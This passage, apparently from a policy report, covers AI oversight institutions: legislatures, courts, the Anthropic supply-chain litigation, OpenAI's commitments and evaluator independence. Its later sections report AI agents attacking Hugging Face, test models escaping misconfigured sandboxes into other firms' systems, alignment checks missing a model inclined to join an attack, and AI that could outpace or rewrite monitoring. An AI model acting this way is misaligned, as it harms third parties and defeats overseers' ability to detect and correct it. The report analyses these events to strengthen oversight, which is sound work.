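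Congress has also been slow to pool what expertise it has. Some Democrats want a single committee on AI, but Lau and colleagues cite a report that several incoming chairs are lobbying against one to protect their own jurisdictions. More than two dozen House members have instead formed an AI safety caucus, which plans to respond quickly to incidents by drawing on members' contacts in industry, government and the intelligence agencies. These contacts may explain a fault faster than a formal inquiry would, but they can stop answering awkward questions, and the caucus has no power to subpoena them.

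The shortage of experts matters most when legislators have to decide whether a model is safe, and less when they want to find out who knew about a problem and what they did next. To find that out, a committee needs documents and patience, and it can question engineers under oath without being able to do their jobs. In November, the chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee made the chip-export figures public by releasing licensing records. But a committee has to know that something happened before it can ask for such records. De Mooy describes a bill, the AI Incident Reporting Act, that would require the Commerce Department to notify congressional leaders after it receives a report of a serious incident. This would help more than hiring a few more staff, because Congress now often learns about incidents from the press.

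Technology companies complain that too many governments are making AI rules. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which states enacted 131. It estimates that federal preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that about $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI. More than nine-tenths of the estimate thus depends on the group's assumptions about how fast businesses would adopt AI and how much they would gain from it, and very little reflects duplicated work. The bill count includes every kind of AI law, and only a few of those laws apply to frontier developers.

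The group's president, Matt Schruers, gave a better example at a debate that Keith (2026) describes in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*. Some laws require a website to verify its users' ages but limit the personal information it may collect or keep to do so. Contradictory duties are worse than repeated ones because extra work won't let a company satisfy both. For frontier developers, the laws in California and New York mostly repeat each other. Filing two incident reports is a small expense for a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars, but the work is harder to dismiss in the first two days after a breach, when the engineers who must write the reports are also trying to contain it.

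SB 53 offers a partial remedy by letting California accept compliance with a federal reporting rule in place of its own if the federal rule is at least as strict. Developers could then file the same form with both governments, and each would still have its own copy and the power to act on it.

Overseers who can only ask questions also can't do much to delay a model. In 2026 the American government held up releases through an export order and a private request, and neither involved several agencies that each had to give permission. The case against more overseers would be stronger if several of them had vetoes, as in the formal models where three reviewers block over a quarter of safe releases. The states' supporters add that a single national rule can be out of date before Congress revises it. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah, said in the same debate that three years of preemption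 would be "a lifetime in AI".

Trahan's federal floor would set a minimum for every state while keeping the state laws and much of their repetition. But a state might require faster incident reports than the federal law and weaker audits. Developers and state attorneys general will disagree about whether such a law is more protective overall, and judges will probably have to settle this new dispute.

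## Courts in the oversight of AI

A judge has to wait until somebody sues, whereas a legislative committee chair can open an inquiry after reading a news story. A lawsuit over AI can then fail for reasons unrelated to how dangerous the model is.

### What a court needs before it can act

To sue in a United States federal court, a plaintiff must have standing, which requires an actual or imminent concrete injury that the defendant caused and a ruling could remedy. The plaintiff must also challenge an act that the law allows courts to review, and show that the act violated a legal standard. The court then needs evidence, and its remedy must come in time.

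Suppose a customer of the water utility in the earlier example learns of the evaluator's warning on day 19 and sues the developer to stop the day 30 release. In a second version, a regulator has the power to block the release but declines to, and she sues the regulator instead.

| What the court needs | Suit against the developer | Suit against the regulator |
|---|---|---|
| Standing | She fears an attack by a stranger, which may never happen | The same problem, and an order to the regulator might not prevent the attack |
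| A reviewable act | The release is a private decision, so she needs a statute or a claim such as negligence | Courts usually leave enforcement choices to the agency |
| A legal standard | There may be none if no law limits the risk | Clear only where a statute obliges the regulator to act |
| Evidence | The evaluator's report, if she can get it | The regulator's own files |
| A timely remedy | An order before day 30 | An order before day 30, and then a decision by the regulator |

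The suit against the developer would probably fail on standing. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), the Supreme Court dismissed a suit by people who feared that the government would intercept their calls, because the harm depended on a chain of choices by others. It also held that they could not create standing by spending money to avoid a harm that wasn't imminent. The utility therefore might not be able to sue over the cost of extra defences. Standing would be easy to show after an attack, but an order against the release would then be too late to prevent it.

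A regulator's decision not to enforce a rule is hard to challenge because, under *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), courts presume that they can't review it. A refusal to make a rule is easier to challenge. In *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007), the Supreme Court rejected the Environmental Protection Agency's reasons for refusing to regulate greenhouse gases from cars because they had no basis in the statute. A legislature that wants courts to oversee an AI regulator could therefore let outsiders petition for rules and require the regulator to answer by a deadline.

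Ayres and Braithwaite proposed giving a public-interest group the same right to sue as the regulator. Congress can write that right into a statute, but the Supreme Court held in *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021) that a plaintiff in US federal court still needs a concrete injury of her own. State attorneys general largely avoid this requirement when they enforce state law in state courts, which don't have to follow the federal rules on standing.

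Some of the government's strongest powers are also the hardest to challenge in court. People who sue federal agencies mostly rely on the Administrative Procedure Act, which doesn't cover the president's own decisions. Congress has also exempted most export-control decisions from the act. To challenge the Commerce Department's June 2026 restrictions on two of its models in court, Anthropic would probably have had to argue that the department had violated the Constitution or plainly exceeded its powers.

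### Who decides what an AI law means

For 40 years, American judges accepted an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute as long as it was reasonable. The Supreme Court ended that practice in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). Judges now decide for themselves what a statute means, although an agency may still persuade them. They still give weight to the agency's findings of fact. Congress can also leave a choice to the agency, for example by telling it to set a "reasonable" limit.

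Suppose a statute forbids the release of any model that poses an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm. How much a model would help an attacker is mostly a question of fact, so a court would be reluctant to overturn what the regulator found in its tests. But the court would decide for itself whether an attack on one city's water supply counts as "catastrophic", because that is a question about what the statute means.

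A judge can now reject a regulator's reading of a vague law even when legislators can't agree to overrule it, which limits the freedom a regulator gains from a divided legislature. This applies equally whether the regulator stretches its powers or interprets the law to avoid its duties. But developers are likely to benefit more often, because a company whose release is blocked clearly has standing and can afford to sue.

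### Regulators whom the president can dismiss

Congress has often tried to shield regulators from political pressure by giving them fixed terms. Members of the Federal Trade Commission serve seven years, and a 1914 law let the president dismiss them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. In March 2025 President Trump fired its two Democratic members without alleging any of these grounds, and one of them, Rebecca Slaughter, sued.

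The U.S. Supreme Court ruled against Slaughter by six votes to three in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026). Chief Justice Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to the president alone so that voters know whom to blame, and that officials who use this power must answer to the president. He added that agencies independent of the president often end up serving Congress instead. Justice Sotomayor dissented, arguing that the Constitution has no clause on removing officials and that the ruling upset more than a century of practice.

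The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) concludes that the decision probably applies to any commission that writes binding rules, decides cases or sues companies in federal court. An AI regulator with power over model releases would do at least one of these. Congress could give the regulator's members fixed terms, but the president could still dismiss them for refusing to approve a particular model.

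On the same day, the Court upheld the Federal Reserve governors' protection from dismissal because of the bank's distinct history, which a new AI agency would lack. An agency that only tested models and published reports might also be exempt from the other ruling, since the justices did not define the limits of executive power. If so, Congress could protect an AI agency's members from dismissal only by denying them the power to stop a model's release.

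The decision may also affect employees below the commissioners. Gillian Metzger, a law professor at Columbia, told the ABA Journal that the majority did not mention an exception for civil service protections, although other precedents support them. If later rulings removed those protections, a president could dismiss the scientists who had tested a model as well as the officials who voted on it.

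The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress could still set voting rules. For example, an AI commission might have five members, at most three of them from the president's party, and need four votes to waive a safety rule. A waiver would require support from the other party. Firing the two opposition members wouldn't help the president, because the remaining three could not reach four votes. But if the commission also needed four votes to block a release, the same firings would leave it unable to block any. Congress would therefore have to apply the four-vote rule only to waivers. Even then, the three remaining members could decline to enforce the safety rule.

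State regulators have become more valuable as a check since the ruling, because the president has no power to dismiss them.

### Anthropic against the Defense Department

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024, under terms that forbade lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In autumn 2025 the Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, asked the company to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two.

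On 27 February 2026, a day after Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei publicly refused, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's products. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with it. In early March Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two statutes with separate routes for appeal. On 9 March the company challenged the designation in a trial court in California and an appeals court in Washington.

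The California judge, Rita Lin, suspended the government's actions on 26 March and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) sets out the test for unlawful retaliation. A plaintiff must show that it engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial motive for the response. The government can still win by proving that it would have done the same anyway.

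Lin found that it had not proved this. Nobody in the department had raised a supply-chain risk until the dispute became public. Its only justification was a four-page memo, written after two of the three actions it was meant to justify, in which the department complained of the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The government also backed away from its claim that Anthropic could access Claude after deployment, and conceded that the model was no riskier than other AI models whose workings are opaque. A few days before the ban, Hegseth had threatened to use a law that would have treated Anthropic as essential to national security.

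The judge also held that the government should have heard Anthropic before punishing it. But she rejected the company's claim that Trump's directive violated the separation of powers. She also left the department free to choose another supplier.

The appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, reached the opposite result on 25 September by two votes to one. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the statute in the California case concerned sabotage by "an adversary", while the one in the Washington case covers manipulation of a product by "any person". Judge Gregory Katsas held that training a model to refuse certain tasks counts as manipulation, whatever the company's motive. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* reports that he also rejected the free-speech claim, finding that the department had excluded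 Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she thought Congress had been concerned with threats like foreign sabotage, not with an American company that openly built safety restrictions into its product.

Both courts could be right about the statutes, which are worded differently, but their conclusions about the government's motive are harder to reconcile. They probably reached different conclusions because they considered different sanctions. A customer that can't agree on terms has an ordinary reason to stop buying, which is closer to what the Washington court approved. That doesn't give it a reason to forbid its contractors from buying the same product for unrelated work, as Hegseth's February directive did.

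An agency with two legal grounds for a decision can lose on one and still enforce the decision under the other. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, observes that the government only had to win once. The designation in Washington remains in force, so defence contractors still cannot use Claude in the work it covers.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*) expected the judges to grant it because the D.C. Circuit had reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases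 since 2018. The government also appealed against Lin's March injunction, but both sides agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled.

The outcome matters for safety because other developers are watching. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* describes a brief in which 17 former officials argued that no company can promise safe products if any safeguard the Pentagon dislikes could lead to such a designation. The department's position also has some merit, because a private company that sets limits on military operations holds power that voters don't control. Amodei accepted that the department, not the company, makes military decisions. But the department could have protected that authority by changing suppliers, and Anthropic had offered to help it do so.

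### Free speech as a defence against state laws

The constitutional right to free speech that protected Anthropic's criticism in California can also protect developers from scrutiny. xAI relied on this right when it sued Colorado on 9 April 2026 over the state's algorithmic discrimination law. According to the National Law Review's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s ‘Algorithmic Discrimination’ Law*, xAI argued that the law would force it to retrain its model, Grok, to express the state's views on fairness, and that the required disclosures were compelled speech. xAI also argued that Colorado was regulating business in other states, because the law applied to any system that affected even one Colorado resident.

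The Justice Department joined the case two weeks later with a different argument, that the law required discrimination by race and sex and so violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection. Colorado has since replaced the law, and judges normally dismiss challenges to laws that no longer exist, so a ruling on these arguments may have to wait for another case.

Earlier rulings give some idea of how legal challenges to state AI laws would fare. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court let California ban the sale of pork from tightly confined pigs, even though farmers raised nearly all of the pigs elsewhere. That ruling makes the argument that a state's AI law unfairly burdens other states look weak. The free-speech argument is stronger, because in 2024 the federal appeals court that covers California blocked parts of a state law that made social media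 companies report how they defined and handled content such as hate speech. Courts are more tolerant of duties to disclose plain facts about a product, so a rule that developers report an incident within 72 hours should be easier to defend than one that makes them publish their opinions about catastrophic risk.

The Justice Department set up its AI Litigation Task Force in January 2026 to challenge state AI laws in court. CBS News' *DOJ creates task force to challenge state AI regulations* lists its intended grounds, including that state laws conflict with existing federal rules or unconstitutionally regulate interstate commerce. Mondaq's *Inside The DOJ's New AI Litigation Task Force* stresses that the task force can't displace a state law by itself. The task force has to persuade judges one law at a time, whereas Congress replaced state rules on airline prices with a statute.

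The Justice Department can also support a developer's lawsuit without bringing its own. In August it filed a statement of interest in xAI's case against Minnesota's ban on AI tools that make fake nude images (Raw Story's *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban* (2026)). Such a statement lets the department argue a point without becoming a party. A small state may find it expensive to defend a law against both a wealthy company and the federal government, even if the law is valid.

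### Attorneys general and OpenAI's restructuring

State attorneys general can sue developers as well as defend state laws in court. On 14 October 2026, eight of them sued OpenAI separately in their own state courts. According to Zweifel-Keegan's *The state enforcement playbook is already spreading beyond social media*, their main allegation is that the company misled the public by marketing ChatGPT as safe while it hurried its safety testing. The suits use ordinary consumer law, so they don't depend on any new AI statute.

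The attorneys general of Delaware and California had obtained safety commitments from OpenAI a year earlier. OpenAI began in 2015 as a charity and later added a profit-making arm. To reorganise that arm as a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated social purpose, it had to satisfy both officials, because they supervise charitable assets and OpenAI is incorporated in Delaware and based in California.

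In October 2025 Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, issued a statement of no objection that depended on several commitments. The charity, now the OpenAI Foundation, appoints and can remove the company's directors. On safety and security, those directors must consider only the company's mission, not its shareholders' profits. The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt a model's release, and its chair can't sit on the company's board. The attorney general receives advance notice of significant governance changes. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, obtained similar commitments in a memorandum of understanding.

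Both attorneys general can go to court if OpenAI breaks these promises, and their general powers over charities let them sue directors who neglect a charity's purpose. But the promises mostly concern who makes decisions, and they don't limit the risk a model may pose. If the company released a model after the committee had ordered a halt, an attorney general could prove the breach from the committee's minutes. If the committee examined a dangerous model and approved it, the attorney general would have to show that its members had failed in their duties, which is much harder than showing that they were wrong. Members of the public generally can't enforce a charity's obligations.

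The attorneys general also had more leverage before the restructuring, because OpenAI had to satisfy them before it could go ahead. Now they have to discover a breach and bring a case.

### Review of the European Commission

A developer can challenge a European Commission decision in the EU's General Court within two months and appeal to the Court of Justice on points of law. The judges leave the Commission some discretion over technical assessments, but since a 2005 merger case, *Commission v. Tetra Laval*, they have checked whether its evidence is accurate, reliable and complete, and whether it supports the conclusion.

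EU courts have more power over the Commission's fines on AI developers than over its orders to withdraw a model. Under Article 101 of the AI Act, the Court of Justice of the European Union has unlimited jurisdiction over fines, so it can cancel, reduce or increase them. If the Commission fined a developer €600 million and the judges thought the breach less serious, they could set the fine at €200 million themselves. They could annul a withdrawal order but couldn't replace it with a milder restriction, so the Commission would have to decide again.

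A challenge does not automatically suspend the Commission's decision. To obtain a suspension, the developer has to show that it would otherwise suffer serious and irreparable harm, and financial loss rarely qualifies unless it threatens the company's survival. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, failed this test in February 2024 when it asked the court to suspend a decision subjecting it to stricter competition rules. A model that the Commission had withdrawn would therefore probably stay off the European market while the case continued.

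Outsiders who think the Commission has been too lenient have much weaker rights. They must usually show that a decision affects them individually, under a strict test from 1963. An evaluator whose warning the Commission ignored would probably fail it. EU law also allows suits over a failure to act, but the Commission can often end such a suit by explaining why it won't intervene. As in the United States, it is easier for a developer to challenge excessive regulation in court than for the public to challenge a lack of it.

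### Whether judges are too slow

These cases show how long courts take when the parties ask them to hurry.

| Case | Time from filing to interim ruling | Time from filing to final ruling by that court |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic in California | 17 days, granted | 171 days |
| Anthropic in Washington | 30 days, refused | 200 days |
| ByteDance in the EU's General Court | About 12 weeks, refused | 8 months |

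Developers release models about as quickly as courts issued the interim rulings. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 and Fable 5.1 about 12 weeks later, and it released Claude Opus 5.5 only 60 days after Opus 5. Both American interim rulings would have arrived before the next model in either series, but every final ruling would have come after it. A judgment about a replaced model still settles what the law requires of later ones, but it does little for people the replaced model has already harmed.

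Anthropic's 17 days may also be unusually short. It is a rich company with experienced lawyers, it could show that it stood to lose billions of dollars, and its evidence against Trump and Hegseth came from their own social media announcements. In the water-utility example, only 12 days remain between the evaluator's report and the release. A judge can issue a temporary restraining order within days or even hours, but only for a plaintiff who already has standing and evidence. A law requiring developers to announce a release and publish the evaluator's main findings a month ahead would help more than a faster court.

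Fines can take far longer to resolve. The Commission fined the chipmaker Intel €1.06 billion in 2009, and the Court of Justice confirmed only in 2024 that the fine was void.

### Whether judges know enough

The Anthropic cases are also relevant to the complaint that judges don't understand AI. One technical question was whether the company could change Claude after the government had installed it. Lin didn't have to inspect the model to answer this, because both sides had to state their positions in writing and the government dropped its claim that the company could. She also sent the lawyers five questions before the final hearing, according to Lawfare.

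The majority in Washington relied on a more doubtful technical inference. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reports that the judges in the majority found it sufficient that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory issue updates. But every software supplier can issue updates, so this reasoning doesn't distinguish a dangerous supplier from an ordinary one. The majority also cited tasks that Claude had refused, although Anthropic had since resolved those problems. The reported refusals are better evidence, because they show that restrictions in a model can interfere with a customer's work.

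When both parties understand the technology, their arguments can make up for a judge's ignorance of it. If a regulator with few engineers faced a frontier developer, the judge might hear only one competent account. American judges can appoint their own experts, though many AI specialists have worked for developers. Judges are better placed to check whether an agency followed its own procedure or gave consistent reasons. Bellamy's objection to judges overruling elected legislators is also weaker in these cases, because the court is holding officials to a law that legislators wrote.

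### Supervisors who leave nothing to review

A regulator could also avoid the courts by working informally. *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, a paper from the research organisation GovAI, examines supervision, in which officials such as bank examiners can demand information from a company and have wide discretion over what to do with it. The paper accepts that supervisors sometimes have real power with little accountability. It argues that supervision should be used only when no other form of regulation can do the job, the goal matters enough to outweigh the danger of giving officials so much discretion, and supervision could achieve that goal. It concludes that supervising frontier AI developers meets these conditions.

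That conclusion is plausible because the risks change faster than a legislature can write detailed rules. But supervision works largely through conversations, and a court needs a decision to review. If a supervisor says she would be "more comfortable" with a later release, the developer may wait a month without receiving an order, and it is unlikely to sue an official whose good opinion it will need for the next model. If the supervisor instead says she has no concerns, the public may never learn that anyone had raised concerns. When OpenAI restricted GPT-5.6 at the government's request, for instance, customers had no order to challenge.

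A legislature could require supervisors to put any request that affects a release in writing, with reasons, and to record the warnings they decide not to act on. Supervisors could show these records to a judge and still keep dangerous technical details secret. Supervision would lose some of the speed and frankness that make it useful, since officials who expect a lawsuit write more cautiously. The loss would be smaller if the duty applied only to requests to delay, restrict or permit a release, and not to routine questions.

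## Shared staff, compute and funding among AI overseers

A supervisor may hope to work for the developer, or may get her technical advice from an evaluator whose access the developer could end at any time. Written reasons would let a judge follow her argument but wouldn't reveal either fact. Ties like these connect most of the bodies that oversee AI. Two reviewers with different legal powers can still make the same mistake, or keep quiet for the same reason, if both depend on one company.

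### Who depends on whom

METR, the non-profit that investigated the Hugging Face attack, has a mixture of these ties. Most of its funding comes from donations. It has never accepted money from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of frontier developers, but it uses "significant free tokens" from the companies. Developers charge for their models by the token, a unit of text, so METR in effect uses the models for free, both in evaluations and in its own research and engineering. It also receives money from Britain's AI Security Institute, and the European AI Office pays it for advice on assessing whether developers could lose control of their systems.

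The table shows these ties and those of other overseers. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is the American government's counterpart to the British institute.

| Body | Staff | Compute | Model access | Money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Its own, plus a Redwood Research scientist for the OpenAI investigation | Free tokens from AI companies | Developers' consent | Donations, the UK institute, a small contract with the European AI Office |
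| Accenture, as Anthropic's evaluator | Its own consultants, working inside Anthropic | Anthropic's systems | Anthropic's consent | Anthropic and Accenture itself |
| UK AI Security Institute | Includes former employees of AI companies | Public supercomputers, but developers' servers for closed models | Developers' consent | British taxpayers |
| CAISI | Has included a former OpenAI researcher | Developers' servers for closed models | Developers' consent | Congress |
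| European AI Office | Its own officials, with technical help from METR | Enough to run tests that other institutes designed | Legal power to demand it | The EU budget |
| Frontier developers | Recruit from the same small pool as evaluators | Their own data centres and those of cloud companies | They control it | Customers and investors, including cloud companies |

The European AI Office looks like the most independent overseer because it can demand access and developers can't cut its budget, but it buys some of its expertise from METR, which needs developers' goodwill. If several developers stopped cooperating with METR, the office would keep its legal powers but might lose some of the help it needs to use them.

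Staff also connect these bodies. In 2024 CAISI's predecessor appointed Paul Christiano, who had worked at OpenAI and founded the organisation that METR grew out of. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety non-profit, both put their names to a single review of the Hugging Face attack, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). The report lists two investigators from METR and one from Redwood, Ryan Greenblatt, who worked under contract to METR and now appears among the technical staff on METR's website.

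*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek et al., 2026) distinguishes authority over an evaluation's design from control of the compute, data, funding and model access it needs. The paper treats a grant as under the evaluator's control, because the donor can't withdraw it at will during the funded period, but treats a provider's free credits as only partly under the evaluator's control. By that reasoning, METR's funding is more independent than its compute.

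A study of twelve African evaluation projects found that teams who designed a test but didn't control what it ran on had at most partial independence. This finding follows partly from the study's definition of independence, which includes being able to run and repeat the test. The study's second set of cases is more informative. In three joint exercises by government AI institutes, the institutes that led each exercise also ran the models. Kenya's institute wrote new tasks on fraud and phishing for the 2025 exercise, but no document records it running a model. An institute can therefore be listed as a co-author of an international evaluation that it may be unable to repeat.

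### How a tie weakens a review

An evaluator that needs access to a developer's next model can feel pressure to please the developer even if the developer makes no threats. Adan and colleagues draw on Meredith Whittaker's account of researchers who rely on industry resources and, without anyone censoring them, avoid findings that might lead to losing those resources. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, acknowledged that METR's need for good working relationships had affected how it designed the project. METR had offered companies a "silent exit option", presumably a way to withdraw without the public knowing. If a company with bad results could leave unnoticed, readers can't be sure that the companies in the report are typical. METR sent its draft to the companies as a notice, not for their approval, so the pressure's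 effect on the terms of the project is clearer than any effect on its conclusions.

The hope of a job could affect an evaluator's conclusions. SEC lawyers who hoped to join private firms had a reason to be strict, but an evaluator's most likely next employer may be the company whose model she is testing, which would give her a reason to be lenient. Former employees of a developer may share its assumptions even if they want nothing from it. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) cites research that found "much cultural or social entanglement" between evaluators and developers' staff, and warns of a monoculture in how they think about risk. Even an evaluator with no financial or career interest in a developer could fail to look for a danger that none of her peers take seriously.

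Evaluators also increasingly use AI models for checking. The investigators at OpenAI had more material than three people could read, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. If an evaluator uses a developer's model to search that developer's records, the model may overlook the same things in the records that it overlooks in its own behaviour. A test by Anthropic suggests this danger is real. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that the company's automated alignment checks found no severe misalignment in an experimental model strongly inclined to join a simulated version of the Hugging Face attack. An evaluator could reduce the risk by running the same search with models from two developers and reading the cases where the models disagree.

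This gets harder if one developer's unreleased model is far ahead of everyone else's. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought warned that a few people with exclusive access to very advanced AI might use it to seize power. They recommended sharing such capabilities among several parties who could check one another. The argument also applies to less dramatic abuses. A developer whose private model can rewrite a monitoring system overnight may be too fast for an evaluator with only last year's public version. But sharing the model more widely creates more opportunities for theft and misuse. Evaluators could use it on the developer's premises, which would keep the weights in one place, but the developer could then lock them out.

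A contractor with several clients also has conflicting duties to them. Anthropic's arrangement with the consulting firm Accenture is not exclusive, and ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* reports that Accenture will do similar work for other developers. Staff who have seen a fault at one company may recognize it at another, but a confidentiality agreement with the first company may forbid them to warn the second.

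### Irregular and the breaches at Meta and Google

One contractor's error can also affect several clients. Cyber tests at Meta and Google led to breaches in 2026, and both involved Irregular, a security company that evaluates models for several developers. Charnock and colleagues note that in the Meta case, a badly configured test environment let a model reach the internet and break into another company's systems.

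Irregular's involvement in both breaches doesn't establish that they came from the same error. One faulty template could have been copied into both tests, or there could have been two separate mistakes. A misconfigured environment is also weak evidence of a shared error, since Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its own models reached the internet through misconfigured environments and entered other organisations' systems.

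Suppose a contractor has ten clients and makes a serious configuration error in 2% of the environments it builds. If it builds each client's environment from scratch, there is an 18% chance that at least one client is exposed, but less than a 2% chance that two or more are. If it copies one template for all ten, there is a 2% chance that all of them are exposed. The average number of faulty environments is the same either way, and the chance that at least two clients are exposed is nearly the same. An investigator who sees two breaches therefore can't tell from the count whether they came from separate errors or a shared template. The investigator would have to compare the configuration files and find out when each was written, who approved it and whether the contractor checked its other clients' environments after the first breach.

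The remedy would depend on whether the two breaches had the same cause. If one template caused both, correcting it would protect every client, and all of them would need an immediate warning. If the errors were separate, the contractor would need better checks on each new environment, and a developer might gain little by switching contractors.

### The terms of an inside investigation

Irregular's clients could at least switch to another firm. A company that lets an evaluator investigate it can restrict the investigation. METR accepted several restrictions to examine the agents that attacked Hugging Face, and Anthropic has begun working out terms for a permanent arrangement.

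| | METR at OpenAI | Accenture at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the evaluator? | OpenAI agreed to let METR in | Anthropic |
| Who pays? | METR | Anthropic, while both companies invest in capacity |
| Who edits the findings? | METR wrote the report, but OpenAI could redact nonpublic information | Unsettled when Anthropic announced the deal |
| Who can end the work? | OpenAI, by withdrawing access | Presumably Anthropic, under the contract |

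METR's investigators planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, because the company agreed to extra visits when they had questions about the data. Charnock and colleagues report that they could not query the model involved or examine the relevant infrastructure data directly. OpenAI also decided which days counted as the incident. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Greenblatt's (2026) summary for Redwood Research, gives these as 7 to 13 July, though Redwood's copy of the report lists dates in scope from 26 June. A developer that sets the dates can leave out an earlier warning, intentionally or not.

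OpenAI could redact almost anything that wasn't already public. In return, METR printed a statement at the front of the report that, apart from redactions noted in the text, OpenAI had removed nothing important to the report's conclusions. This is useful because a developer that cut a damaging passage would have to let METR tell readers that something important was missing. The statement doesn't cover evidence that OpenAI never gave METR.

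A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the report blamed OpenAI for demanding such restrictive terms and then taking credit for an independent investigation. The commenter wanted access like that of the NTSB, which can demand evidence. METR has also asked for much more access. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR thinks investigators need to run every model involved, see complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar incidents. Without this access, outsiders can describe what the agents did but will struggle to find out why they learned to do it.

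Anthropic's Dario Amodei promised in September 2026 to give outside evaluators continuing access, with desks, company laptops and permissions like those of the company's own risk team. Under his proposal, Anthropic could redact secrets but not remove findings for being unfavourable. OpenAI's Sam Altman then also promised employee-like access. Such access lets evaluators see a great deal, but promising it doesn't settle who chooses them or whether they can publish.

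Six days after Amodei's essay, Anthropic named Accenture as its first embedded evaluator in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for such work. Anthropic acknowledges in the announcement that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it. The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly, although Anthropic thinks the money should eventually come from a pooled fund or from governments. METR may join part of the scheme at its own expense.

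On the day of the announcement, more than 100 AI researchers published a letter setting minimum conditions for evaluators: developers should not own or govern them, they should have no other significant business with developers, and their pay should not depend on their findings. The Accenture deal has trouble meeting the condition on other business. In December 2025, Accenture and Anthropic had set up a joint group to bring Anthropic's models to Accenture's corporate clients, and planned to train about 30,000 Accenture staff to use them. A harsh report on the models could therefore hurt Accenture's sales. A fixed fee would formally meet the pay condition, but an evaluator that expects the contract to come up for renewal can still see its income as depending on its findings.

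METR meets these conditions more easily, but the Straits Times reports that David Sacks, the former White House adviser, has questioned its independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. As worded on its website, METR's ban on donations names developers' employees but not their investors. A donation from an investor is a weaker tie than a contract because the investor can't dictate a report, but METR could answer the criticism better by extending the ban to investors.

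### What each remedy removes

The simplest remedy is to ban evaluators from owning shares in the companies they assess. Kalkar and colleagues would exclude anyone who directly holds equity in the company, or whose immediate family does. Such a ban is fairly easy to check, but it covers only what people own now. It would still allow an evaluator who hopes for a job with stock options next year, or one whose employer sells consulting services to the developer.

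Kalkar and colleagues propose to deal with the employer's interests by changing who pays evaluators. A law would make developers contribute to a common fund, and a separate administrator would choose and pay the evaluator for each job, much as in the Gujarat trial. They would also ban evaluators from selling advice on fixing the faults they find. The problem they describe is real, but several of the paper's authors work for organisations that evaluate AI and might receive money from such a fund, so their proposal needs close scrutiny for a possible conflict of interest.

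Pooled funding can still leave the recipient dependent on its donors. Meta set up an irrevocable trust for its Oversight Board, which hears appeals about content on its platforms, and initially gave it $130 million over six years. Meta can't take the money back, but the board depends on the company for further funding. The compulsory fees that American drug companies pay to the agency that reviews their medicines are a more secure source of funding, but the industry negotiates with the agency every five years before Congress renews them. A fund for AI oversight would be safer from such bargaining if a legislature set the fee by formula and made it permanent.

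An administrator who assigns evaluators could still give developers some say in who evaluates them. The International Atomic Energy Agency can't send an inspector to a country that has not accepted that person, partly because countries want to protect industrial secrets. An AI developer could similarly object to an evaluator who had just left a competitor. Objections would need to be limited in number, or a developer could keep rejecting evaluators until the administrator sent a lenient one.

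Governments could also give evaluators public computing power. This would replace free tokens for some purposes, such as analysing transcripts with a model whose weights anyone can download. It would do little for tests of a closed model, because the model runs on servers the developer owns or rents. Public money to buy tokens at the normal price would at least stop developers from presenting access as a favour, though they could still close an evaluator's account.

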